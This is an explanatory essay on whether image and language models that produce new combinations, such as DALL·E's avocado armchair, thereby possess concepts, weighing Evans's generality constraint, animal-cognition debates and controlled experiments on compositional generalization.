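# Does novel compositional output show that a model possesses concepts?

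## What is the argument from new combinations to concepts?

In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL·E, a program that produces pictures from written captions. One caption in the demonstration was "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". In its announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), OpenAI placed such pictures under the heading "Combining unrelated concepts" and wrote that the program seemed to relate the back of the chair to a halved avocado and the cushion to the pit. The armchair is still a stock example in a debate about what such programs have learned.

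Someone who has never seen an avocado-shaped armchair can still imagine one on hearing the phrase. The usual explanation is that this person already has the concepts AVOCADO and ARMCHAIR (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) and combines them. When a program produces the same combination, one might explain its success in the same way and conclude that it has both concepts too.

OpenAI claimed less than some later accounts did. It wrote that some of the objects were unlikely to exist in the real world, but such objects could still appear in the training data. In the technical paper that followed in February, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) discussed a tapir made of accordion and saw in it signs of a "rudimentary ability to compose unusual concepts". Some papers from 2023 made stronger claims. *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review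 of AI-generated art, credited DALL·E with combining concepts "never seen together", on the grounds that it can handle captions that were not in its training data. That does not follow, since a new caption can describe a combination that was in the training data. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) cited the avocado chair as an image from outside the training data and as a demonstration that such models can compose.

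### How the models produce their output

A generative model is a program that produces new text, pictures or other data after training on many existing examples. Language models do this for text. They split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a long list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then update each list and can use information from earlier tokens to do so. The last layer gives a score to every token that might come next. The program converts the scores into probabilities, picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the actual next token in the training text gets a higher probability.

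The original DALL·E applied this method to pictures. One network learned to compress each picture into a 32 by 32 grid of codes, with 8,192 possible codes. A second network, with 12 billion parameters, learned to continue a caption with the 1,024 codes of a matching picture, one at a time. The first network then turned the codes back into pixels.

Many later image generators, including those in several controlled experiments on new combinations, are diffusion models, which work differently. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes the process in two halves. In the forward half, the training procedure gradually adds random noise to a picture until no trace of the picture remains. In the reverse half, a network learns to undo this. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, using a numerical version of the caption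 to steer towards a picture that fits.

Nobody tells these programs which part of a picture is the avocado. If a model ends up with a separate internal state for avocados, that state is a by-product of learning to predict codes or remove noise. The training task gives little indication of whether a model has such a state. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) stress in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, many different internal mechanisms could do well at predicting the next token.

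### Testing for new combinations

The argument concerns compositional generalization, the ability to handle familiar elements correctly in combinations that were absent from training. The smallest example has two colours and two shapes.

| | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | in training | in training |
| Blue | in training | only in the test |

The model trains on pictures of red circles, blue circles and red triangles. The training set includes many blue shapes and many triangles, but no blue triangles. The researchers then ask for a blue triangle. A program that had only stored its training pictures could return a blue circle or a red triangle, but both would be wrong.

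Papers differ on how new a combination must be. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) requires only that a model that matches the true distribution of pictures for the combinations in its training data also match it for some strictly larger set of combinations. Okawa and colleagues' formal definition requires the new combination to differ from every training combination in at least two properties. The blue triangle differs from the blue circle only in shape, so it meets the first standard but not the second. Neither definition depends on how the model produces its output.

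Three older terms from philosophy and linguistics are related to this one. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) traces their history. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. It can be read as a claim about language or about the psychological process by which speakers work out a meaning, and the argument about models needs the psychological reading. Productivity is the capacity to form and understand an unlimited number of new sentences or thoughts from a finite stock of elements. Systematicity is the connection between being able to think one thought and being able to think structurally related ones. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that these two abilities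 would be independent in a neural network without constituent structure, so a network might acquire one and lack the other.

Systematicity can describe a model's behaviour or what produces that behaviour. A model is behaviourally systematic if it succeeds, by whatever means, on combinations that researchers left out of its training, which is what the blue triangle tests. It is representationally systematic if it succeeds because it has internal states that stand for the elements and their roles, and reuses those states across combinations.

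### Four things called a concept

Suppose a researcher reports that a model has learned the concept "red". In current writing this can mean at least four things.

In experiments like the one with the triangles, a concept is usually a factor of variation, meaning a property that varies across the training data. Okawa and colleagues call colour a "concept variable" and red one of its "concept values". *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) applies a similar usage to text, defining a concept as a hidden variable, such as tense, sentiment or topic, that has a fixed set of values and helps to generate the words. Concepts of this kind are properties of the data, so a set of coloured shapes varies in colour whether or not anyone trains a model on it.

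Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models work internally, often use "concept" to mean something inside the model. While a model processes an input, each layer computes a list of *d* numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in *d*-dimensional space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, "red" corresponds to a direction φ in that space. The projection of the activations *h* onto that direction, φᵀ*h*, measures roughly how strongly red is present, and adding a multiple of φ to *h* pushes the output towards red. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the concept, a reusable unit of information, from the feature, the geometric structure that carries it. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions. The standard example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, that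 responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When researchers amplified this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

A concept can also be the meaning of a word. OpenAI used the term this way when it wrote of "concepts expressible in natural language". *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defines a concept as a set of rules that describe objects, so the rules for what makes a poem a haiku are a concept but Abraham Lincoln's birth year is not. In this sense, the evidence that someone has a concept is that they can define the word and apply it correctly.

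Philosophers mostly use "concept" to mean a constituent of thought. A thinker who has RED can judge that an apple is red, wonder whether an unseen cube is red, infer that a red thing has a colour, and decide to paint a fence red. RED is part of all these thoughts, and Gareth Evans's generality constraint requires anyone who has concepts to be able to recombine them freely in this way. This is the sense that matters when people ask whether a model possesses concepts, and some machine-learning work uses it too. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) concludes from four experiments that language models learn human-like logical concepts and compose thoughts with them. But *From Found to Designed* (2026) judges that the features recovered from language models still fall far short of human concepts, which are structured, hierarchical and compositional. The two conclusions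 need not conflict, since the first is based on how well models fit human behaviour in learning rules and the second on what researchers have found inside models.

"Concept" can mean a factor of variation in data or a constituent of thought, and it is easy to slide from the first meaning to the second. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) opens by suggesting that generative models owe their abilities to a capacity to "identify and manipulate abstract concepts" in their training data, which on its own sounds like a claim about thinking. The paper later defines "concept" as broadly equivalent to "factor of variation". By its definition, a model has the capability to alter a concept if, for any class of pictures in the training data, it can produce pictures of a class that differs only in that factor. In the basic experiment, the model is trained on large red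 circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested on whether it can produce a small blue circle. It receives two numbers instead of a caption and returns a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

Park and colleagues found that a model can manipulate colour, in the sense that it can produce a small disc in blue pixels although its training never paired that size with that colour. A reader who reports that the model "has the concept of colour" claims far more, for instance that it can think of the sea as having a colour. The experiment provides no evidence about that. Park and colleagues define their term clearly, but they add that their usage is inspired by cognitive science, which makes it easier to mistake the narrower claim for the broader one.

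### The argument and what each step needs

With "concept" in the sense of a constituent of thought, the argument runs as follows.

1. The model produces a combination that was absent from its training data.
2. The best explanation is that the model recombines separable components, one for each element of the combination.
3. Those components are concepts.

Therefore the model possesses the concepts that it combines.

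Novelty is hard to establish for large commercial models. OpenAI trained DALL·E on 250 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, which already contains many absurd images. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, searched the web for some of the captions, including "burrito animals" and "cartoon daikon", and found similar pictures, according to the BBC's *AI draws dog-walking baby radish in a tutu*. Ramesh and colleagues checked for overlap with two standard sets of test images. They found about 21% of one set and 12% of the other in their training data, and leaving these images out made no significant difference to the scores. Such a check can find copies of particular pictures, but it would not show whether the training data contained avocado-shaped cushions or pear-shaped chairs. Someone would also have to decide how similar a training image can be before the avocado armchair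 no longer counts as new. Researchers who build their own training sets avoid most of this problem because they choose what to leave out.

The model must also combine the elements correctly, and reliably enough that luck and selection do not explain its success. For each caption, OpenAI generated 512 pictures and displayed the 32 that a separate model, CLIP, ranked highest. These pictures are good evidence of what DALL·E can produce, but not of what it usually produces. OpenAI reported that DALL·E confused which colour belonged to which object when a scene had several objects, and that rewording a caption without changing its meaning often gave no correct picture. Asked for a hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals. These errors matter because a thinker must also put the right elements together in the right way. The thought that the hedgehog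 wears the sweater differs from the thought that the dog does, although both contain the same parts.

The step from novelty to recombination is an inference to the best explanation. Noam Chomsky and others made this inference about people, who understand sentences they have never heard. They proposed internal machinery that assembles meanings from parts, since learned associations between stimuli and responses seemed unable to extend beyond familiar cases. As Russin and colleagues point out, this explanation works only if speakers actually use such machinery, not merely if their language can be analysed that way. Evans made the point with a toy language of ten names and ten predicates, which yields a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them, while another knows the hundred sentence meanings separately. The two can't be told apart within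 the language. Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence and checking whether the speaker understands it with the other predicates. A speaker who knows only the list of sentence meanings will not.

The blue triangle is much the same test for a model, and success is evidence against a bare list, but it does not show that the model has separable components. A model might draw avocado armchairs by blending many loosely similar pieces of furniture, using internal states that have nothing in common with the ones it uses to draw avocados in salads. The combination would be new, but no single component would stand for avocados across its pictures. To rule this out, researchers would have to find a state that tracks avocados in varied settings, show that the model uses the same state in the new combination, and change the state to see whether the picture changes accordingly.

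Even then it remains to show that the components are concepts. Some children's books have pages cut into three strips, so that a child can put the head of a giraffe on the body of a diver and the legs of a hen. The book yields combinations that nobody ever printed, and it does so by recombining separable components, each of which contributes the same thing every time. Nobody credits the book with the concept GIRAFFE. A model's components are vastly more flexible than paper strips, but flexibility alone does not say what makes something a constituent of thought, and for that one needs a theory of concept possession. (Consciousness is a separate matter: whether a system has concepts and whether there is anything it is like to be that system are different questions.)

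Beckmann and Queloz address this problem for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They concede that an internal state can correlate with the bridge, and with nothing else, without being about the bridge. Some theories also require the state to help cause the model's behaviour towards the bridge in a way that explains the model's success, and some require that the concept can be applied incorrectly. They argue that language models plausibly meet these further conditions, and they call the result a "functional analogue" of conceptual understanding.

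## What does the generality constraint require?

Gareth Evans stated the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He held that someone who can think that *a* is F, for example that the kettle is hot, must have "the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought" that *a* is G, "for every property of being G of which he has a conception". So if the person also has some conception of what it is to be expensive, they can think that the kettle is expensive, even if they have never had a reason to.

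That formulation varies only the predicate, but Evans meant the subject to vary too. In a footnote he placed the thought that *a* is F "at the intersection of two series of thoughts". One series keeps the subject: the kettle is hot, the kettle is expensive, the kettle is empty. The other keeps the predicate: the kettle is hot, the soup is hot, the sun is hot. As Clapp and Duhau point out in *Varieties of the generality constraint* (2011), Evans wrote as though *a* and F stood for objects and properties in the world, when they have to stand for the thinker's concepts. This matters because a person can have one concept of a thing and lack another. A child who has the concept WATER but not the concept H₂O can think that the puddle is water, and the constraint does not require the child to be able to think that it is H₂O.

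### One ability in many thoughts

Evans based the constraint on his view that thinking that an object is F exercises "two separable capacities". One is the capacity to think of that object, which the person also uses in every other thought about it. The other is a conception of what it is to be F, which the person also uses in thinking of other things as F. Hilary Putnam, reviewing *The Varieties of Reference* in the London Review of Books, stressed that on this view thoughts are exercises of structured systems of abilities, not sentences or symbols in the brain. A neural network could therefore satisfy the constraint even if nobody can find symbols in it, but it would fail if, for example, it used no single ability across its various dealings with hot things.

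This makes the constraint a claim about what underlies performance. Suppose two systems give sensible answers about hot kettles and hot soup. The first uses the same grasp of heat in both cases, while the second uses separate, unrelated routines for kettles and soup. Their answers may match word for word, like those of the two speakers of Evans's toy language, but on his view only the first system could be thinking the same thing of the kettle and of the soup.

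The constraint, "whoever can think this can think those", is also only a necessary condition, so a failure counts against attributing the concept, but a success does not establish it. All mammals have backbones, but an animal with a backbone may not be a mammal. Success can still be evidence, and it is stronger evidence when fewer systems without concepts would have succeeded. But that inference depends on a comparison with those systems, which the constraint does not address. The constraint also applies only to someone who already has at least one thought. Nobody doubts that the person with the kettle does, but whether an image generator does is part of the dispute.

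Philosophers have had most success using the constraint to rule out mental states as conceptual. In *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, Jacob Beck (2012) applied it to analogue magnitude states, the rough representations of quantity that let people and animals compare two crowds without counting. He argued from experimental evidence that these states do not recombine as the constraint requires, and concluded that their content is not conceptual. Richard Heck drew a similar distinction between belief and perception, but Duhau (2009) disputes the argument for it in *Conceptuality and Generality*.

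### Three things that Evans left open

To test a creature or a program against the generality constraint, we must first decide what sort of ability the constraint requires, what counts as entertaining a thought, and which substitutions the thinker must be able to make. Clapp and Duhau built a schema around these three decisions. They regard Evans's formulation as a template that yields many different principles, depending on what we decide.

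Someone is able to think a thought, roughly, if they would think it under certain conditions, but it is unclear which conditions. Many readers give up on "The cat the dog the boy owned chased ran away", although they know every word and construction in it and could work it out with pencil and paper. Linguists would say that these readers have the competence to understand the sentence but that limited memory impairs their performance. This distinction is harder to draw for a model. An image generator may get a combination right once in fifty attempts, or only after the user rewords the caption. Another might manage it after a further week of training, but if that counted as an ability, nearly every network would have nearly every ability. OpenAI applied a lenient standard when it displayed only the highest-ranked pictures for each caption.

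Entertaining a thought can likewise be defined strictly or loosely. Evans set a strict standard, requiring the thinker to know what it would be for the thought to be true. One could instead require that the thinker have a way of checking whether it is true, or merely recognize that it is the sort of thing that could be true. The weakest standard requires only recognizing a sentence as grammatical. A language model could meet this standard by telling well-formed sentences from scrambled ones, but few people would take this as a sign that it had the concepts the sentences express.

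The last decision is which substitutions count and how many of them a thinker must manage. Ungrammatical strings such as "kettle soup hot" don't count, and Evans also wanted to exclude some grammatical ones. The constraint could then require the thinker to manage all the remaining substitutions, most of them, just one, or even, as Clapp and Duhau mention for illustration, exactly seven.

The three settings have to be balanced against one another, because the constraint is implausible even for people when all three are at their strongest and trivial when all are at their weakest. An argument can go wrong by using a weak version of the constraint to show that a creature satisfies it, and then a strong version to draw conclusions from that.

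Clapp and Duhau add that the constraint has to be relative to some representational system with its own grammar. They imagine a creature whose inner "sentences" are like phrase-book entries, except that they have no parts. The creature would automatically pass a test that required it to handle every rearrangement of its sentences' parts, because there would be nothing to rearrange. A researcher who tests a model with phrases such as "blue triangle" is using the grammar of English, and even a perfect score doesn't establish whether anything inside the model has a matching grammar.

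### A grid of nine thoughts

Suppose a model trains on five of the nine combinations below, and researchers then test it on the other four. For simplicity, assume that a correct output counts as entertaining the thought.

| | is red | is cracked | is floating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup | in training | in training | new, correct |
| The boat | in training | new, correct | in training |
| The lamp | new, correct | in training | new, wrong |

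The strong reading requires every substitution. The model learned "the boat is floating" in training. Anyone who can think this, and who also has the concept LAMP, must be able to think that the lamp is floating. The model cannot, so it lacks at least one of the concepts LAMP and FLOATING. We cannot tell which from the grid, because the model is right about all six remaining cells whether we remove the column for floating or the row for the lamp. On this reading, a score of eight out of nine means that the model has at most five of the six concepts, and that the apparently correct answers in at least one column or row came from something other than possessing the concept.

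The weak reading requires only that each subject combine with some other predicate, and each predicate with some other subject. The model passes easily, even if it fails on one combination, because it can combine the lamp with redness as well as cracks, and floating with cups as well as boats.

A program that only stored its five training examples would narrowly fail the weak reading, because it would have no second predicate for the lamp and no second subject for floating. If the training set also included the red lamp and the floating cup, the same program would pass without producing anything new. With all nine examples stored, it would seem to pass the strong reading too. Neither reading includes a condition about training or novelty, because Evans's principle concerns what a thinker is able to think, not how the ability arose. New combinations matter as evidence, as they did in Evans's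 test with a new name, because a thinker with a single ability to think of things as floating can think of a floating lamp without being taught that combination.

### Absurd thoughts

The grid is controversial because it includes odd combinations of subject and predicate. For example, "the number seven is floating" is grammatical, but it is unclear what thought it expresses. Evans added a proviso that the predicates must suit the category of the subject. This would exclude the example from the grid, so a thinker's inability to think it would not violate the generality constraint.

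In *The generality constraint and categorial restrictions*, Elisabeth Camp (2004) rejects the proviso, using examples such as "Caesar is a prime number" and "Life's but a walking shadow". Such sentences often have a substantial inferential role, meaning that other thoughts follow from them. If Caesar is a prime number, then Caesar is a number, and some number crossed the Rubicon. Hearers rely on such inferences to interpret metaphors. To understand what Macbeth means about life, they have to know what follows from something's being a shadow. Camp sees no good reason to deny that a sentence with such a role can be true or false, and concludes that competent thinkers can, and should be able to, grasp these thoughts.

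If she is right, strange prompts are a fair test of a model, and perhaps an especially good one, since the model is unlikely to have encountered the combination before. The proviso would also be hard to apply to models, because someone defending a model could call any failure a category mistake. Clapp and Duhau, discussing a similar defence of human thought, observe that one would need a way to identify category mistakes that does not depend on which combinations the thinker can manage.

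Charles Travis raised a different doubt in 1994. He argued that if entertaining a thought requires grasping what would make it true, then ordinary people fail to entertain many of the thoughts that the constraint requires of them. Clapp and Duhau illustrate this with an example adapted from John Searle. Everyone knows roughly what would make "Obama passed the health care bill" true. "The health care bill passed Obama" is also grammatical, but without context it calls to mind no particular state of affairs.

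Camp's argument about inference helps only partly here. One can infer that something passed Obama, but not what sort of passing is meant. A setting is easy to supply, though. If people are told that a clerk wheels the bill down a corridor in a trolley and overtakes the president, they know what would make the sentence true. So people might still meet a strong version of the constraint if it allows some help from context. The same allowance would then have to apply to a model that fails with a bare phrase but succeeds once the user describes a scene.

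### The bee with two ways of finding its way

The debate about animals made it important to settle how many substitutions a thinker must manage. Peter Carruthers attributes concepts to honeybees, partly because they use what they know about places flexibly. *On Being Simple Minded* (2004) describes a bee that has the information that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. The bee flies 200 metres north if it is at the hive and wants nectar, and 200 metres south if it is at the nectar and wants to go home. The same stored state guides both actions, depending on how its parts relate to the bee's position and goal.

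But a bee that scouts for a new nest site probably never represents how one possible site lies relative to another. Carruthers replied that never forming a thought does not show an inability to form it. For example, people's beliefs imply that mountains are "less easy to eat than rocks", but nobody thinks this except as a philosophical example. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on a generous notion of ability, and Carruthers allowed that bees might also lack the inferential powers to work out how two sites are related.

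Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, considered a harder case. Bees navigate by the sun outside the hive, and by gravity and smell in the dark inside it. A bee might be able to think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is now above it, but not that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. Its mind may have no way to combine the two kinds of spatial information. The bee would then be unable to form the thought, rather than just uninterested in it, and a constraint that demanded every recombination would deny it concepts.

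Carruthers takes this to show that the demand is too strong. His weak version says that if a creature can think Fa, then for *some* other concepts G and b that it could have, it must be possible for it to think Ga and to think Fb. This still excludes some cases. A female Australian digger wasp builds a tower over her burrow, using her body as a measure, and stops when the tower is three body lengths high. Carruthers does not credit her with a concept of length, because she does not combine it with enough else. But by "possible" he means possible in the broadest, metaphysical sense. Taken at face value, that makes the requirement very weak, since a creature could meet it even if it were unable to think the thought in any circumstances it will ever encounter.

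Bernardo Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, objects that the weak version is too permissive. A module, a specialized and largely isolated part of a mind, would satisfy it by combining a handful of representations in a few ways fixed at birth, even if none of those representations could ever be used for anything else. His second objection draws on Evans's reason for holding the constraint. If a bee recognizes yellow flowers with one module and a yellow hive with another, each module has something that one might call YELLOW, but these are two separate capacities, and Evans required the same capacity in both thoughts. Daniel Weiskopf similarly argued, in *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010), that a mind made up entirely of modules cannot satisfy the constraint and so cannot support conceptual thought.

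Clapp and Duhau reply to Carruthers that the bee does not violate even the strong version of the constraint. On his own description, they say, the bee seems to have two representational systems with different grammars. A thought that combined a solar bearing with a chamber located by smell would be ungrammatical in both, and the constraint requires only grammatical combinations.

This reply answers one objection about the bee but concedes another. If the two systems are separate, each may be fully general within its own domain, but the bee then has no single concept of the hive that it uses both indoors and outdoors, which was Aguilera Dreyse's objection. The reply also needs independent evidence that the systems are separate. The bee provides some, because it uses different senses in the two places. Without such evidence, someone could excuse the model's failure with the floating lamp in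 the grid above by claiming that it represents lamps in one system and floating things in another, which would only redescribe the failure.

### Thinking without a prompt

Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, looks for a position between two traditions. One reserves concepts for creatures with language, which she thinks makes conceptual thought too rare. The other grants concepts to anything that systematically recombines its representations, which she thinks makes it too common. Unlike Evans, she proposes a sufficient condition for conceptual thought, which is that a creature can entertain many of the possible recombinations independently of any particular stimulus. The requirement of stimulus independence is important for models, most of which do nothing until someone gives them an input.

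Stimulus-independence can be understood as a condition on how an episode of thinking begins. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, notes that people use concepts to work out what to do or what is the case "unprompted by a current incoming stimulus". A program that runs only when a user submits a request does not do this, but it is hard to see why that should affect which concepts it has. A woman who fell into a dreamless sleep after every conversation, and woke only when somebody asked her a question, could still think about lamps that were nowhere near her and plan what to do with them while she was awake. She would not lack the concept LAMP just because she needed a question to wake her.

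On a better interpretation, the constraint concerns whether the content of a thought depends on the current stimulus. A frog that can represent a fly only while one is in view has a representation tied to its stimulus, whereas a person can wonder whether there are flies on Mars. By this standard a model has an obvious point in its favour, since it can draw a lamp from a caption when no lamp is present. But the usual tests of new combinations are poor evidence of stimulus-independence, because the caption supplies the combination. A user who asks for a floating lamp has already combined the two elements, and the model only has to follow the request. A person who could think of a floating lamp only when someone else mentioned one would be unable to do much of what concepts are for.

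It would be more telling if a model solved a problem by arriving at a combination that nobody had given it. For example, one might ask a language model how to mark a swimming route at night, without using the words "floating" or "lamp", and see whether it suggests a floating lamp. Language models also extend their own earlier output, so the immediate input to a later step can be text that no user wrote. A system that acts only when prompted can therefore meet Camp's condition in the second sense, at least in its behaviour, while failing it in the first. An image generator that renders captions one by one offers much less opportunity to test whether it meets the condition in the second sense.

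The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn does not accept that concepts need this kind of independence. He argues that it is unclear what stimulus-dependence amounts to, and that having a concept is a matter of having the right sort of representation, which in principle requires no particular mental ability. He uses experimental evidence to argue that some perceptual representations of objects are already conceptual before the creature can use them in inference. If he is right, a test of what a system can do with its representations may miss concepts the system has. No version of the generality constraint would then be part of what it is to have a concept, although recombination could still be good evidence of one.

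### A program small enough to inspect

At least one group of researchers has applied the constraint directly to an artificial system. In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019) built a program that learns about 27 objects, identified only by number. Every object has a mass, a charge and a size, each with three possible values, but the program isn't given this information. It can perform six experiments, two for each property. For instance, the outcomes of hanging an object from a spring and striking it with a fixed momentum both depend on its mass. Each experiment has three possible outcomes, so there are 18 possible predictions. In every round, the program gets an object, chooses one prediction, and earns a reward if the prediction is correct.

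The program's memory is a network with three layers: 27 nodes for the objects, nine intermediate nodes that have no meaning at the start, and 18 nodes for the predictions. To make a prediction, the program takes a random walk from the object through one intermediate node to an outcome. It moves from node *i* to node *j* with probability

P(*j*|*i*) = *h*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *h*ᵢₖ,

where *h*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. All weights start at 1, and a reward increases the weights of the two connections that the program has just used. After five million rounds, the intermediate nodes had largely come to function as labels. One of them might link the nine heaviest objects to a high reading on the scale and also to the matching outcome of the striking experiment.

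To test whether the labels were useful, Ried and colleagues left one pairing of an object with an experiment out of training. The three-layer programs predicted the result correctly 69% of the time on average, with a spread of 25 percentage points. A simpler program that connected objects directly to predictions learned its training pairs far faster, in about 10,000 rounds, but never beat the one-in-three rate expected from guessing on the missing pair. The three-layer program had labelled the object by its behaviour on the spring, and could use that label to predict the result of the experiment it had not tried with that object.

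Ried and colleagues conclude that these labels partly satisfy the generality constraint. Each label applies to several objects, which they regard as moderate compositionality, similar to what Carruthers considers enough. They do not claim that the program meets Evans's full demand.

The case has one great advantage over the grid, which is that anyone can look at the network and see that it uses the same node for different objects and in different experiments. This is close to what Evans meant by a common ability. But the program uses its labels very narrowly. It labels an object only to make a prediction, so it cannot consider whether a light object might be heavy without mislabeling it. The generality constraint is about which thoughts a thinker can entertain, and people can entertain thoughts they believe are false. Ried and colleagues also gave the program nine intermediate nodes, exactly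 as many as there were values to represent, so it did not have to discover how many labels it needed.

### How much failure is too much?

Evans suggested that the constraint might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". If people with gaps in their thinking still have concepts, a single failure does not show that a model lacks them. Camp's condition requires many recombinations and Carruthers's requires some, but neither specifies how many.

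A number would not help much anyway, because the same score can have quite different causes. Suppose the model in the grid, which failed on the floating lamp, succeeds when the user asks for a plainer background. Its failure then resembles a reader's trouble with the cat, the dog and the boy, in that it had the resources but something else interfered. Like the reader, the model could fail in this way and still have both concepts.

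Suppose instead that the researchers add more rows to the grid and find that the model can draw floating bowls and tubs but not floating chairs, kettles or books. It succeeds only with objects that look like boats. Its success with the cup would then be no sign that it has the concept FLOATING, and its failure with the lamp would be typical. Adding more columns could also show that the problem was with the lamp, if the model failed to draw broken or upside-down lamps too. Both patterns are consistent with the original score of eight out of nine. A failure counts least against the model having the concepts when there is independent evidence of what caused it and both elements work in other new combinations, and counts most when the model starts failing as soon as the combinations stop resembling its training examples.

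## What can image generators combine, and do their pictures express thoughts?

It is hard to tell why a commercial image generator fails on a particular combination, because outsiders don't know its training data or how well it handles each element alone. Several groups have therefore trained small generators from scratch on pictures simple enough to score one property at a time.

### One object with several properties

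Okawa and colleagues used 5,000 pictures of single shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. A three-digit code replaced the caption. The code 000 meant a large red circle, and the other training codes, 100, 010 and 001, each changed one digit. The hardest test was 111, a small blue triangle, which differs from every training picture in at least two properties.

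The model learned rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data, but it drew mostly in red, the most common colour in the training data, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it learned to use blue in combinations that differed from a training picture in one property. It began to draw small blue triangles only around the fortieth pass, and quite suddenly.

Okawa and colleagues trained three simple classifiers to estimate the probability that a picture had the right shape, the right colour and the right size. They then multiplied the results:

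accuracy = *p*(shape) × *p*(colour) × *p*(size).

If all three probabilities are 0.9, their average is 0.9 but their product is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Multiplying also explains much of the suddenness. If shape and size have already reached 0.95 while colour is stuck at 0.2, the score is 0.18. When colour then rises to 0.95, the score jumps to 0.86, although only one skill has improved. In the experiment, colour was the last skill to develop. An average would have risen more smoothly, but it would also have given a small red triangle two thirds of the marks when the target was a small blue one.

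A toy model extends this to any number of skills. If a network has probability *p* of acquiring each of *n* skills at every step, and never loses one, then the probability that it has all of them after *t* steps is

P = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.05, the chance that a single skill has been learned after 20 steps is 64%, but the chance that all three have been learned is only 26%. After 50 steps, the chances are 92% and 79%.

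A model may fail to produce a combination only because it sometimes gets individual properties wrong. If it gets each property right nine times in ten, it will get about a quarter of three-property combinations wrong, even if it has no trouble combining them. We would have reason to suspect a separate problem with combining only if the model's accuracy on combinations were much lower than the product of its accuracies on the individual properties.

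However, the model did not always keep these skills separate. When Okawa and colleagues trained it on pictures in which the properties varied together, it drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this, and some of it made the model lose combinations it had already learned.

### Abilities that a prompt does not bring out

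In the experiment described earlier, a model has to draw a small blue circle without having seen one. Park and colleagues repeated this experiment five times. With ordinary prompts, some models drew small blue circles almost without error after about 8,000 training steps, while others never managed it.

They then tried two other ways to get the partly trained models to produce the picture. They exaggerated the colour in the input, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), or they added a component for "blue" to the model's internal activations while it generated the picture. Both methods worked consistently across the five runs, from about 6,000 training steps. In a similar experiment with photographs of celebrities, a model given ordinary prompts for women with hats still drew women without hats after two million steps. When the researchers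 changed its internal activations, it drew the hats.

So a model can fail to produce a combination on request even when it has the ability to. Pushing "blue" into the network did not work before about 6,000 steps, so something in the model must have changed by then. This counts against the objection that the researchers did the combining themselves. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished network that processes the input and put it into earlier versions. Versions from about the same stage onward then drew the right pictures, which suggests that later training mainly connected the input to an ability the model already had.

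Whether this counts as an ability depends on the first decision that Clapp and Duhau identified, which concerns the conditions under which a thinker must succeed. Exaggerating the colour is like giving someone the first letter of a word on the tip of their tongue, and most people would agree that someone who then finds the word knew it all along. Changing the activations is more like stimulating a patient's brain during surgery. If a patient could name hats only while a surgeon applied a current, we would say that some of the machinery for naming hats was intact, but we might hesitate to say that the patient could name them.

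*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with one picture of an unfamiliar combination, such as a digit in a new colour. The method searches a trained model for prototypes, which are pictures at local peaks of the model's learned probability distribution, and blends those that best match different parts of the example. This reproduced unseen combinations better than using the example alone or the nearest familiar class did. The trained model evidently contained useful pieces, but the example picture and the researchers' procedure determined how to put them together.

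### What the training has to provide

Some image generators don't do well even with single shapes. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, repeated the test of shape, colour and size with two kinds of model. DiT is a diffusion model, so it learns to predict continuous quantities. MaskGIT divides a picture into patches, hides some of them, and learns to choose the right code for each hidden patch from a fixed list. The table below gives the percentage of pictures in which all three properties were correct.

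| Model and form of instruction | Familiar combination | One property away | Two properties away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, separate values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| DiT, text | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| DiT, text with omissions | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT, separate values | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| MaskGIT, text | 84.1 | 52.0 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT, text with omissions | 85.2 | 19.9 | 0.3 |

A program that chose each property at random would get all three right 12.5% of the time. MaskGIT's 0.7% is far below that, which suggests that it tended to produce familiar combinations.

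To find out which difference between the models was responsible, Farid and colleagues built intermediate versions that changed one feature at a time. Hiding patches did no harm, and neither did compressing the pictures with a codebook, as long as the model predicted continuous values. The largest improvement came from having the model predict continuous values instead of choosing from a list. Larger networks, longer training and different learning rates did not fix MaskGIT's failure, but adding a second, continuous training task improved its performance.

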